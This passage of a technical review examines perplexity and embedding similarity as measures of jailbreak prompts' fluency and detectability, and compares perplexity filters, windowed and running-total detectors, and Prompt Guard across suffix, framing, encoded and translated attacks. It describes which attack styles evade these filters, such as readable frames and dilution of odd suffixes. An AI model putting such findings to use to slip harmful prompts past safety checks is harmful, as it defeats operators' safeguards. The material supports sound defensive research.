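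**The tokenizer**, the program that splits text into tokens, also affects the result because perplexity is an average per token. The 40-token prompt in the example has a total surprise of 240 nats. If another tokenizer split the same text into 60 tokens and the model gave the text the same total probability, the average would be 4 nats and the perplexity 55 instead of 403. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this difference, but not differences between models.

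Papers can also score different **spans** of text. For the suffix attack in the example, a researcher could report a perplexity of 20 for the request, 403 for the whole prompt or 8,103 for the suffix. The Gemini report scores only the part an attacker might control, such as an email the model has retrieved, so the result would not be comparable with a score for the whole conversation. A suffix scored after its request can also have a different perplexity from the same suffix scored alone.

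The last choice is **how to average across prompts**. Suppose five prompts have perplexities of 20, 25, 30, 40 and 8,100. Their median is 30 and their mean is 1,643. Averaging their logarithms and then taking the exponential gives 87. Only the median is close to the perplexity of a typical prompt in this set. The texts that Wang and colleagues scored had a mean perplexity of 412 and a standard deviation of 3,546, so a few extreme texts must have contributed much of that mean.

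### What else changes perplexity

Wang and colleagues tested whether texts of similar quality have similar perplexity. They used GPT-2 Large to score 2,786 texts of 3 to 481 tokens from Wikipedia articles rated "good" or "featured". They assumed that all the texts were well written, so a sound measure of quality should have given them similar scores.

#### Length

Short texts had higher and more variable perplexities. Most texts with fewer than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, while scores were relatively stable above about 100 tokens. The model has little context for predicting the first tokens of a text, and in a short text these tokens make up a large share of the average.

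Two 17-token sentences about the Great Fire of Rome had perplexities of 62.8 and 65.7 when scored separately. Joined together, they had a perplexity of 31.9, because the first sentence made the second much easier to predict. If context made no difference, the joined text would have had a perplexity of about 64.

Benchmark requests are often short, so a plain request may have higher perplexity than a long jailbreak prompt made from it, even if both are equally well written. Researchers could remove much of this bias by comparing each prompt's perplexity with that of ordinary texts of similar length.

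#### Repetition

Wang and colleagues also repeated the end of each text. Meaningless repetition makes writing worse, so if perplexity were a good measure of fluency, it should have risen for nearly every text.

| Change to each text | Mean perplexity | Texts whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 412 | n/a |
| Last token repeated once | 235 | 70.2% |
| Last 5 tokens repeated once | 50.2 | 39.2% |
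| Last 10 tokens repeated once | 35.7 | 2.4% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated 12 times | 4.84 | 0% |

In the second row, perplexity rose for most of the texts even though the mean fell by almost half. A researcher who saw only the mean would wrongly conclude that one repeated token usually makes a text more predictable. With longer repetitions, both columns show that perplexity fails as a measure of fluency. Some of the fall comes from the added length, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, but length and repetition both lower the score without improving the writing.

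Language models are good at continuing a pattern, so repeated text has low surprise. Suppose someone writes the 20-token request from the earlier example five times, and each token after the first copy has a surprise of 0.5 nats. The first copy contributes 60 nats and the other four contribute 40, for a total of 100 nats over 100 tokens. The perplexity is therefore 2.7, compared with 20 for the request written once.

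Later work found the same weakness when using perplexity to score the output of language models. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, altered models' internal states to make them mention a chosen topic, then scored the resulting text. Strong alterations often made the models repeat a single word or phrase. Perplexity did not match the coherence ratings, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that highly repetitive text can score well despite being incoherent. They did not treat their perplexity results as particularly meaningful.

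Franca and Tong built a more extreme case by listing the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web pages in order of frequency and repeating the list until it filled 1,024 tokens. The result has no grammar, but its perplexity was 19.6, close to the 17.1 for real web pages and lower than the 20.7 for text from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters.

Repetition could account for most of this. A perplexity of 19.6 over 1,024 tokens means a total surprise of about 3,050 nats. If the repeated tokens contributed almost none of that, the first 400 tokens could average 7.6 nats each, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2,000. Windowed perplexity would probably detect a text like this, because some windows would fall entirely within the first pass through the list.

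#### Lack of variety

A similar problem affects averages over a whole set of texts. Franca and Tong show that the average total surprise of a generator's texts is

H(G) + D(G‖R)

Here G is the distribution of texts that the generator produces and R is the scoring model's distribution. H(G), the entropy of G, is larger when the generator's output is more varied. D(G‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far G departs from R. A generator can therefore lower its perplexity by writing more like the scoring model or by producing less varied text. It gets the best possible score by always repeating the scoring model's most probable text. So an attack method that reuses one predictable template could score better than a method that writes varied, natural prompts.

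Very low perplexity isn't a sign of human-like writing. In *Please Make it Sound like Human*, text rewritten by the language model Mistral-7B had a perplexity of 9.03, far below the 23.69 for the human reference, while two older models scored 26.69 and 27.15. The paper interprets Mistral's low score as a sign of over-smooth writing, but says differences in register or sentence structure may also contribute. How close a text's perplexity is to that of comparable human text is a better measure of naturalness than how low it is.

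#### Punctuation and rare words

In Wang and colleagues' study, removing the final punctuation mark from each text raised the mean perplexity from 169 to 280, and removing all punctuation raised it to 690. Removing all punctuation does make text harder to read, but a missing full stop at the end rarely matters to a reader. The effect also varied between texts, as removing the final mark lowered one sentence's perplexity from 140.1 to 106.6 but raised a section heading's from 952.6 to 1,870.9.

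The study's averages probably exaggerate the effect on normal sentences, because some of the "high-quality" texts were headings or list entries with unusual spacing and symbols left over from preparing the dataset. Removing the punctuation from one entry, for a guitarist, raised its perplexity from 711 to 50,442, which by itself would add about 18 to the mean across all 2,786 texts. The results for longer repetitions are more convincing, because repeating the last ten tokens lowered perplexity for almost every text.

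Rare words raise perplexity even in perfectly fluent sentences. Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, compare "He is a citizen of France" with "He is a citizen of Tuvalu". The second sentence is just as fluent, but a model will usually find its last word less likely. They propose a score called SLOR, which subtracts the effect of word frequency:

SLOR = (1/n) (ln p_M(S) − ln p_u(S))

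In this formula, p_M(S) is the language model's probability for the sentence S, and p_u(S) is the product of the probabilities of the sentence's tokens without context. If "Tuvalu" adds 5 nats more surprise than "France" both in context and on its own, the two sentences get the same SLOR. This correction could be useful for jailbreak prompts, which often contain technical terms.

SLOR sometimes leads to the same conclusion as perplexity. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) found that the two scores ranked its systems very differently overall, but had a correlation of −0.98 when large language models were left out. That is almost perfect agreement, because lower perplexity and higher SLOR are both better.

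#### Adding a second measure

Some researchers combine perplexity with a measure of variety. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) squares a measure of how many of a text's two-word sequences are distinct, then divides by the logarithm of perplexity. For the running example, using tokens instead of words and the share of two-token sequences that are distinct as the measure, the score is about 0.33 for the plain request, 0.17 for the request with odd tokens, and 0.04 for the request repeated five times. This ranking is much more sensible than the one by perplexity, which puts the repeated request first.

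*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* also reports Flesch Reading Ease, which depends on the number of words per sentence and syllables per word, and the average cosine similarity between neighbouring sentences. Neither can replace perplexity, because scrambling the words within a sentence leaves its Flesch score unchanged, and a text that repeats one sentence gets a perfect similarity score.

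### Agreement with ratings of fluency

Researchers can also ask people or language models to rate fluency directly. The agreement between these ratings and perplexity ranges from none to very strong, depending largely on which texts a study includes.

Kann and colleagues compared several automatic scores with human ratings of 2,955 texts from four systems that shorten sentences or short paragraphs. Perplexity had a correlation of 0.325 with the ratings when calculated over words and 0.344 over word pieces, compared with 0.454 for word-based SLOR. The average log-probability, which is perplexity without the exponential, reached 0.403 over words. The exponential stretches out the highest scores, which weakens a linear correlation. The correlations may also be low partly because the raters agreed only modestly with one another.

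*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 combinations of models and methods for steering what a model writes about, using a language model to rate fluency from 0 to 2. Perplexity had a rank correlation of 0 with rated fluency. The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81.

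The ratings were fairly reliable. The language model and human raters gave the same score to 1,004 of 1,188 texts, and their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.62. Perplexity did so badly partly because several of the steering methods made models repeat a word over and over, which lowered both perplexity and fluency. Another method produced ornate sentences that were fluent but hard to predict. The type-token ratio did well because repetition was the main fault, so it would be a poor choice for detecting gibberish suffixes, whose tokens may all be different.

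Franca and Tong's results support this explanation. Across 12 trained text generators, perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the preferences of a language-model judge. When they added four artificial generators that produce incoherent text, the correlation fell to 0.46. They also collected 300 human comparisons of 35-word extracts from the trained generators and real text. The judge's ranking of the 12 generators had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ranking. Perplexity matched the human ranking about as well, with a correlation of about 0.66, calculated here from their published results. But the generator with the lowest perplexity came ninth of the 12 in the human ranking.

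Researchers have measured very little of this on jailbreak prompts. In the closest test, Corbo and colleagues asked 81 people to compare pairs of prompts from four sources: ordinary benchmark questions, reworded versions produced by their own testing tool, an existing collection of jailbreak prompts, and prompts from an automated attack. There were 60 comparisons, ten for each pairing of sources. Raters chose on a five-point scale, and the researchers converted their choices to scores from −1 to 1.

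The raters found the benchmark questions slightly more fluent than the reworded ones, by 0.14, and the reworded ones clearly more fluent than the jailbreak collection, by 0.50. Perplexity gave the same order. Corbo and colleagues take this as support for using perplexity as a proxy for fluency, but three groups can be ordered in only six ways, so a match could easily occur by chance. The ratings matched perplexity less well for the automated attack, and the raters showed no significant preference between it and the jailbreak collection. Agreement between raters was also low, with kappas from 0.07 to 0.37 on the five-point scale. The study compares group averages, so it cannot show whether perplexity identifies the more fluent of two individual prompts.

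Two papers on jailbreak attacks include their own ratings of prompts. In *PAPILLON* (2024), 30 volunteers rated the naturalness of 50 handwritten jailbreak prompts and 50 generated ones. The handwritten prompts averaged 3.66 and the generated ones 4.60. *GASP* (2024) averaged a language model's readability scores over 100 prompts and reports that the results agreed with a human survey. These ratings give some idea of how prompts read to people, but they compare attack methods and do not test perplexity as a measure of fluency.

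Given the results on other kinds of text, perplexity can probably separate unreadable suffixes from ordinary prose. There is much less reason to trust its ranking of two readable prompts, especially if they differ in length or one is repetitive. To test this directly, researchers could have people rate individual prompts of each kind, matched for length, and compare the ratings with the logarithm of perplexity.

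Language models could do much of this rating more cheaply, but the choice of model matters. One of the four judges that Franca and Tong tried did not pick a winner in 93% of comparisons, and its ratings were almost unrelated to human preferences. A safety-trained judge may also refuse to process jailbreak prompts. Macocco and colleagues found that safety training often prevented their judge from returning one of the scores they needed for toxic text. If a judge refuses the most openly harmful prompts, the average fluency rating will exclude them.

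## Perplexity as a measure of how easily a prompt is detected

A perplexity filter flags any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a chosen limit. These filters catch most unreadable suffix attacks but almost no readable attacks. A prompt with low perplexity is therefore likely to pass this kind of filter, but low perplexity is weak evidence that the prompt would escape detection by a safety classifier, a filter that works on meaning, or a human reader.

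### How a perplexity filter works

To build a filter, a defender chooses a scoring model, uses it to score a collection of ordinary prompts, and sets a threshold that few of them exceed. The filter flags every new prompt above the threshold. The defender can block flagged prompts or send them to a slower, more accurate check.

The detection rate is the share of attacks that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of ordinary prompts that it flags. If a defender scores 10,000 ordinary prompts and places the threshold just below the 100th-highest score, the false-positive rate on that collection is 1%. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary prompts, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

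The defender must also choose whether to measure perplexity over the whole prompt or over shorter windows. A whole-prompt filter with a threshold of 400 would miss the previous section's 200-token example, in which fluent text surrounds 20 unusual tokens. A filter that scores ten-token windows would flag it even at a threshold of 1,000.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds with the AUROC (or AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the score is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, attacks usually score lower than ordinary prompts.

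Attacks are rare in most traffic, so even a filter with a low false-positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, including 1,000 suffix attacks, and its filter catches every attack.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of flagged prompts that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,900 | 1% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.04% | 400 | 71% |

### Early results on suffix attacks

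Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 prompts with machine-generated suffixes and about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections. Nearly 90% of the prompts with suffixes had perplexities above 1,000. A small group had perplexities below 18 because their suffix was still a placeholder, one punctuation mark repeated. Alon and Kamfonas did not count these as real attacks.

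Most ordinary prompts in good English had far lower perplexity than the attacks, but some scored ten times higher. These were typically single words or short phrases, especially ones with foreign words, mathematics, code, misspellings or unusual symbols. Some one-word messages, such as "continue", had no defined perplexity.

To choose a threshold, Alon and Kamfonas used the F2 score, which penalises a missed attack more heavily than a false alarm:

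F2 = 5D / (5D + 4M + A)

Here D is the number of attacks detected, M the number missed and A the number of false alarms. The best single threshold was 997. A small classifier was also trained on two inputs, the prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. The table compares the methods on the test set. The approximate counts are calculated here from the published F2 scores.

| Method | F2 | Suffix attacks flagged (of 359) | Ordinary prompts flagged (of about 26,000) |
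|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | Nearly all | About 250 |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | About 335 | About 50 |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 355 | About 1 |

Raising the perplexity threshold from 400 to 1,000 avoided about 200 false alarms but missed about 25 more attacks. Even at 400, the detector flagged only about 1% of ordinary prompts, but these false alarms were still more than half as numerous as the attacks. Using prompt length as well as perplexity caught most of the missed attacks and removed nearly all the false alarms. Length helped because a suffix attack contains a full request plus a suffix, while the ordinary prompts with extreme perplexities were mostly very short.

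This improvement may not carry over to other attacks. All the suffix prompts came from one method at its default settings and started from a placeholder of the same length, so their final lengths probably varied little. The classifier may have partly learned the typical length of that method's output. Placing a suffix prompt inside a long fluent text would make it longer and lower its perplexity, which could lead the classifier to misclassify it as an ordinary prompt.

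The classifier detected none of the 23 handwritten jailbreak prompts in the test set. Alon and Kamfonas had collected 79 such prompts, including these 23, and their perplexities were similar to those of ordinary text.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, from the same year, compared whole-prompt and windowed filters on five models, each of which scored the perplexity of its own input. It set the thresholds at the highest scores among the plain harmful requests in a benchmark called AdvBench. None of those requests could therefore trigger either filter, but the thresholds did not control the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts. Both filters caught at least 99% of suffix attacks on every model.

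On average, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% to 16% between models, even though the instructions were the same. The paper rounds the false-positive rate to about one in ten prompts and calls this untenable for a filter that discards what it flags. It suggests sending flagged prompts to other defences, or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

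The paper also tested adaptive attacks, which were optimised for both low perplexity and a harmful answer. When low perplexity was weighted as heavily as possible without making the attack fail, nearly all of these prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. Meeting both goals at once was difficult with the optimisation methods available in 2023, and developers of later suffix methods have made fluency an explicit aim.

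The best window length varies across studies and models. *Baseline Defenses* found that ten tokens worked best on average for suffixes of different lengths, while 20 worked best in Google's tests on Gemini. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, the best length was one, ten or 15 tokens, depending on the model. A published window length is therefore only a starting point for a defender with a different scorer or different traffic.

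### Results on readable attacks

Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* compares readable and unreadable attacks under the same filter. Indirect prompt injections are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model retrieves, such as an email. Their purpose differs from that of jailbreak prompts, but a perplexity filter scores the text of both in the same way.

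Google set the threshold so that the filter flagged 1% of ordinary emails. The filter caught 75% of the unreadable attacks made for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75% of those made for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught none of the readable attacks that two other methods produced for either model. The task and the false-positive rate were the same throughout, so readability most likely explains the difference in detection rates.

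#### The 2026 audit

*Breaking the Assumptions*, the August 2026 audit of six defences, tested a perplexity filter on 100 readable jailbreak prompts, gathered mainly from public sources. It ran them on six models at five thresholds and counted each combination of prompt, model and threshold as one record. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, including the 346 that were successful jailbreaks.

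The number of records overstates the amount of evidence. Sending a prompt to another model doesn't change its text, so unless the scorer also changed, the filter assessed only 100 different texts. It flagged none of them, but a 95% Wilson interval, the type the audit uses for its other results, still allows a true detection rate of up to 3.7%. Granite 4.1 also accounted for about 260 of the 346 successful jailbreaks, while two of the other models had none.

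The audit calls the filter a "token-ratio detector" with a sliding window of ten tokens and thresholds of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10. The thresholds appear to be multiples of some baseline, but the audit does not define the ratio, name the scoring model or report any perplexities. If the filter compared each window's perplexity with that of ordinary text, it would be surprising that it flagged nothing, because one unusual name can more than double a window's perplexity and long role-play prompts often contain several. The detector may have used a less sensitive statistic.

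Two other results are hard to interpret. The audit lists 803 records that the "token-ratio heuristic" filtered although no score was above the threshold, and does not explain how this differs from flagging them. The attack success rate on Phi-4 was 24% without the filter and 11% with it, although a filter that never flags anything cannot change a model's answers. Chance variation between runs could account for some of the difference, and the 803 records might account for the rest.

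The audit did not measure false alarms on ordinary prompts, so its published data do not fully support its claim that the attacks score at or below the ordinary range and that no threshold could therefore work. The broader finding that perplexity filters miss readable jailbreak prompts is much better supported, because it agrees with the Gemini evaluation and with Alon and Kamfonas's failure to detect the 23 handwritten prompts.

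#### When attacks score lower than ordinary text

Attacks can have lower perplexities than ordinary text, and there is direct evidence of this from another setting. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studied documents that an attacker plants in a collection to spoil the answers of a model that retrieves from it. With perplexity computed by Llama-2-7B, the AUC for detecting planted documents by their high perplexity was 0.548 for general questions and 0.760 for questions that require combining several facts. For financial questions it was 0.197, so a planted document had a higher perplexity than a genuine one only about a fifth of the time. The mean perplexity of the financial documents was 11.4 for planted ones and 20.1 for genuine ones.

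A defender could reverse the rule and flag unusually predictable documents, but *Beyond Explicit Refusals* warns that on the financial collection this would penalise the most reliable genuine passages. The reversed rule would also do worse than guessing on the other two collections, where the planted documents tended to have higher perplexities. Whether planted documents have higher or lower perplexities than genuine ones depends partly on how predictable the ordinary text is, which a defender has to measure.

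### Fluency and stealth

Yi and colleagues state the common view that jailbreak prompts with lower perplexity are less likely to be detected by defence classifiers and therefore succeed more often. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) calls perplexity a "de facto constraint" on attacks because perplexity filters are an established defence. This reasoning holds for such filters, but detection also depends on who or what is looking for the attack and how many false alarms they accept.

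How easily a prompt is detected can vary greatly even between detectors that use the same token probabilities. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* compared several such detectors on its mostly fluent suffix attacks. With Llama-2-7B as the scorer, whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC of 0.46, as expected given the study's matched ordinary prompts. The best windowed filter reached 0.77, and a detector that kept a running total of surprise reached 0.92.

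The running total works as follows. For each token, the detector calculates a value z, which is positive if the token is more surprising than a baseline and negative if it is less surprising. It then updates the total W:

W_new = max(0, W_old + z)

In ordinary text, positive and negative z-scores roughly cancel out, so their running total keeps returning to zero. If a fluent suffix has 40 slightly surprising tokens, each with z = 0.5, no single window looks extreme, but the total rises by 20. A prompt that counts as stealthy against a whole-prompt filter could therefore be easy to detect with the same scoring model. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* also uses individual token probabilities rather than one average for the prompt.

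High perplexity does not always make a text conspicuous to people. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives three short sentences with their GPT-2 perplexities:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

The typo barely affects a human reader, but it would push the sentence's perplexity over the threshold of 1,000 that Alon and Kamfonas tested, also with GPT-2. Replacing "good" with "bad" reverses the meaning but changes the perplexity much less. For this reason, the paper warns against using perplexity to judge whether a change to a text is imperceptible.

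Low perplexity can even make a prompt easier to detect. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for tools that developers can put around a language model, describes a rule that divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags results above 89.79. A prompt of length 2,000 with a perplexity of 20 scores 100 and is flagged, but with a perplexity of 40 it would score 50 and pass. The rule relies on many handwritten jailbreak prompts being long and predictable. It is not a strong detector, since it catches 31.19% of the jailbreak prompts in NVIDIA's dataset with a false-positive rate of 7.44%. Still, a less fluent prompt of the same length would be harder for the rule to detect.

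Detectors that examine meaning can find attacks that a perplexity filter misses. In the Gemini evaluation, the perplexity filter caught none of the readable attacks. Researchers then asked the model whether its input contained an injected instruction. Gemini 1.5 Pro identified at least 98.7% of the readable attacks made by each method, with a false-positive rate of 2%. Gemini 1.5 Flash identified 65% of the attacks from one readable method and 88% from the other, with no false positives. Trained safety classifiers also check for harmful content, which a prompt can express in fluent language.

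*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested attacks that try to make a language-model judge overrate a response. It measured detectability separately with a windowed perplexity filter and with 16 human annotators who knew about the possible attacks. The annotators recognised 96% of the responses with an added appeal to authority and about half of those that an attack had only lengthened. Another attack changed the instructions given to the writing model and inserted no fixed phrases. The annotators flagged 14% of its responses, hardly more than the 12% of untouched responses that they wrongly flagged. An untrained or unsuspecting reader would probably notice fewer attacks.

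The share of prompts that pass a named detector at a stated false-positive rate would be a more informative measure of stealth than average perplexity. For a perplexity filter, researchers should also report the scoring model, the window length and the ordinary prompts used to set the threshold. A threshold based on encyclopaedia passages could flag a lot of code and casual chat, while one based on chat messages would have to be higher and might let more attacks through. An average perplexity omits these details and can hide the few prompts in a set that a filter would catch.

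### The case for keeping a cheap filter

Perplexity filters are still useful to defenders, as long as other defences deal with readable prompts, because they can remove a whole class of automated attacks with little computation. If the model that answers the prompt also scores it, the filter adds almost no work, because the model already calculates the token probabilities. A separate scorer needs more computation. NVIDIA reports average times of 115 to 157 milliseconds on a graphics processor and two to three seconds on an ordinary processor.

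NVIDIA also has a rule for detecting suffix attacks. It uses GPT-2 Large to score the beginning and end of any prompt longer than 20 words, and flags perplexities above 1,845.65. The rule catches 49 of 50 suffix prompts, but NVIDIA took the threshold from those same 50 prompts, so this is not an independent test. Its false-positive rate is 0.04%, far below the roughly 9% for windowed perplexity in *Baseline Defenses*, probably because the threshold is higher and the rule ignores very short prompts, which often have extreme perplexities. NVIDIA warns that the rate will be significantly higher for code and languages other than English.

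The filter's benefit also depends on attackers not adapting to it. When Google's researchers optimised attacks against Gemini 2.0 with a perplexity filter in place, the best attack from the method that produces unreadable prompts succeeded on 68% of test prompts without being flagged. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tested whether defences could stop a model from writing the word "purple". They broke every defence they tried that processes the model's input, using knowledge of how it worked. A perplexity filter may still stop attackers who reuse old suffixes, and it can make new ones harder to produce.

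The filter's effect also depends on how the defender combines it with a safety classifier. If every prompt goes to both, the filter can catch suffix attacks that the classifier misses, but it adds some false alarms. If the defender uses the filter to select which prompts reach the classifier, this saves computation but may reduce protection. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* tested the second arrangement on 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them suffix attacks. The classifier was the first version of LLaMA Guard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text, which took about half a second per prompt.

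The best windowed-perplexity filter avoided 18.2% of the calls to LLaMA Guard, while a detector that kept a running total of the model's uncertainty about the next token avoided 42.2%. When combined with LLaMA Guard, the two had nearly equal F1 scores, 0.81 and 0.82, where F1 gives missed attacks and false alarms equal weight. But all the attacks in this test had machine-made suffixes. In real traffic, a readable framing attack would often score low enough to skip LLaMA Guard, even though LLaMA Guard would be much more likely than the filter to recognise it.

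## Why similarity and fluency diverge between kinds of attack

A suffix attack usually scores well on similarity and badly on perplexity, while a framing attack usually does the opposite, because the two measures respond to different features of the added text. Cosine similarity falls when the added text is long or off topic, even if it reads well, while perplexity rises when the text is hard to predict, even if it is short.

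### Where each kind of attack falls

The two simple models from earlier sections can score the same prompts. Suppose the original request has 20 tokens, and each ordinary token has a surprise of 3 nats and each odd token 9 nats. The odd text is unrelated to everything else, so its cosine with the request is 0. A fluent frame is loosely related to the request, with a cosine of 0.5.

| Text scored | Tokens | Similarity | Perplexity |
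|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 20 | 1.00 | 20 |
| Request with an odd suffix | 40 | 0.71 | 403 |
| Request in a fluent frame | 200 | 0.58 | 20 |
| Request in a fluent frame, with an odd suffix | 200 | 0.58 | 37 |

Every text in the table contains the whole request. The suffix prompt has higher similarity than the framed one because the suffix doubles the length of the text, whereas the frame makes it ten times as long. The suffix prompt also has much higher perplexity because half of its tokens are odd. In the last row, the frame dilutes the odd suffix so much that the prompt scores almost the same as an ordinary framing attack.

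Measured scores only partly fit this pattern. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) scored prompts from eight published attack methods, sampling 500 prompts per method for each of five target models. They measured similarity with the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 and perplexity with GPT-2. They also ran Llama Prompt Guard 2, Meta's classifier for detecting jailbreak attempts, which comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters. For seven of the methods, the table gives the range of the five per-target averages.

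| What the text looks like | Method | Similarity | Perplexity | Flagged by the larger classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request plus a machine-chosen suffix | GCG | 0.53–0.81 | 21–1,025 | 54–98% |
| Long template plus a machine-chosen suffix | SAA | 0.48–0.51 | 20–38 | 100% |
| Request in pieces inside a longer text | DrAttack | 0.33–0.36 | 15–19 | 2–54% |
| Readable clues to the request | Puzzler | 0.40 | 33 | 100% |
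| Readable prompt written by a language model | PAIR | 0.64–0.81 | 37–60 | 26–56% |
| Request in a standard computer encoding | Base64 | 0.10–0.12 | 86–96 | 0% |
| Request translated into Zulu | Zulu | 0.14–0.20 | 958–1,156 | 0–4% |

The published tables give each method a label, malicious or benign, and a share. The last column is based on the assumption that each share belongs to the label beside it. The eighth method, a collection of handwritten prompts, is left out because its similarity and perplexity had a standard deviation of 0.00 on every target. Five hundred different prompts are very unlikely to all be equally similar to their requests, so those figures may come from a single pair of texts.

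GCG, the best-known suffix method, had a similarity of 0.80 or 0.81 on three targets. In the averaging model, a prompt has a similarity of 0.81 when the request makes up about 58% of the text and the rest is unrelated. GCG's perplexity was about 1,000 on two targets, as expected, but only 21 to 42 on the other three.

The longer readable texts had low perplexity and moderate or low similarity. SAA had similarity of about 0.5 and perplexity of 20 to 38, close to the 0.58 and 37 in the last row of the worked table, which describes the same mixture of frame and suffix. DrAttack had the lowest perplexity of the eight methods on every target, but its similarity never exceeded 0.36.

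Rewriting attacks lower similarity by changing the request's own words. In an example from *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam, 2025), a 12-word request for a software tool becomes a 32-word appeal to shared values. The new version reads well but drops the verb that stated what the tool should do. This change should shift the embedding, and the shift may reflect some loss of intent as well as new wording.

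The effect varies greatly between prompts. PAIR, which may reword the request, frame it or do both, had a mean similarity of 0.81 on two targets, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.25. Since the scale stops at 1, its output probably includes many near-copies of the request and some prompts that are very different from it, so the mean describes neither group well.

#### Encodings and rare languages

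Encoded requests get low similarity scores even when a model can decode them. Gemini 3 Flash could largely do so in another of Li and colleagues' experiments, where it scored 98.3% on a science test whether or not the questions had been reversibly transformed.

The perplexity of an encoded request depends on how the tokenizer splits it. Base64 prompts had perplexities of only 86 to 96, although no one can read them at sight. Tokenizers tend to cut such text into many short pieces, and a short piece has fewer plausible alternatives than a word does. If a 20-token request becomes 90 encoded tokens at 4.5 nats each, its total surprise rises from 60 nats to 405. Its perplexity is only 90, because perplexity depends on the average surprise per token, which rises from 3 nats to 4.5.

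Zulu prompts scored about as badly as the worst GCG prompts on perplexity and far worse on similarity, though a Zulu speaker might find them perfectly fluent and faithful. GPT-2 and the encoder were trained mainly on English, so both scores largely reflect how well these models handle Zulu. A multilingual encoder and scorer would probably give these prompts scores much closer to those of ordinary rewriting attacks.

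### What length does on its own

Length can produce part of the apparent trade-off even if the quality of the writing doesn't change. A longer frame dilutes the request, which lowers similarity, and gives the scoring model more context, which lowers perplexity. For example, suppose that the first 20 tokens of any text average 4 nats of surprise and all later tokens average 3, and that the frame again has a cosine of 0.5 with the request.

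| Tokens in the frame | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 33 |
| 80 | 0.65 | 25 |
| 180 | 0.58 | 22 |

These four prompts contain the same request, and the longer ones are no better written, but a plot of them would show measured fluency improving steadily as similarity fell.

Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam's measurements are consistent with this effect. A plain request followed by a short ordinary phrase averaged a GPT-2 perplexity of 52.5, while two sets of persuasive rewrites averaged 26.7 and 23.6. Length may not explain the whole gap, because benchmark requests are terse commands and language models tend to write predictable prose.

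Ordinary texts of similar length can serve as a control for perplexity, but similarity needs a different control. One option is to insert each original request word for word into harmless text as long as the jailbreak prompt's additions, then measure the result's similarity to the request. If the jailbreak prompt scores no lower than this control, dilution by the added text is enough to explain its distance from the request.

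### The plain request as a limiting case

If similarity and fluency were the only goals, the best jailbreak prompt would be the original request. Its similarity to itself is exactly 1, and no altered version in the first worked table beats it on either measure. Its perplexity may be higher than that of a long story, but mostly because it is short.

Attackers alter a plain harmful request because models usually refuse it. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam sent 520 plain requests to six models, and the attack success rate ranged from 0.77% to 21.35%. With persuasive rewrites, the range was 27.69% to 71.73%, although a request counted as a success if any one of its seven rewrites worked. Some direct requests also succeeded in the red-teaming challenge in *Guarding the Guardrails*, which puts them in a separate category called "No Technique".

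Similarity and fluency are therefore in tension because a jailbreak prompt must also avoid refusal or detection. This rules out the plain request and probably many texts close to it. An attacker can then add odd tokens, which raises perplexity, or change the context or wording, which lowers similarity. Hossain and colleagues account for this by marking down near-copies of the request in their combined score.

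The third requirement rules out different texts depending on the system that enforces it. The larger version of Prompt Guard flagged only 1.8% of the plain requests in Hossain and colleagues' dataset, but 60.0% of the jailbreak prompts made from them. The smaller version flagged 32.1% of the plain requests and 61.6% of the jailbreak prompts. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the added strategies make harmful prompts easier for a safety model to interpret. A simpler explanation is that Prompt Guard responds to the style of a jailbreak attempt, which a plain request lacks. Against the larger version, a plain request would score best on similarity, score reasonably well on perplexity and usually go undetected, leaving only the target model's own refusal to stop it.

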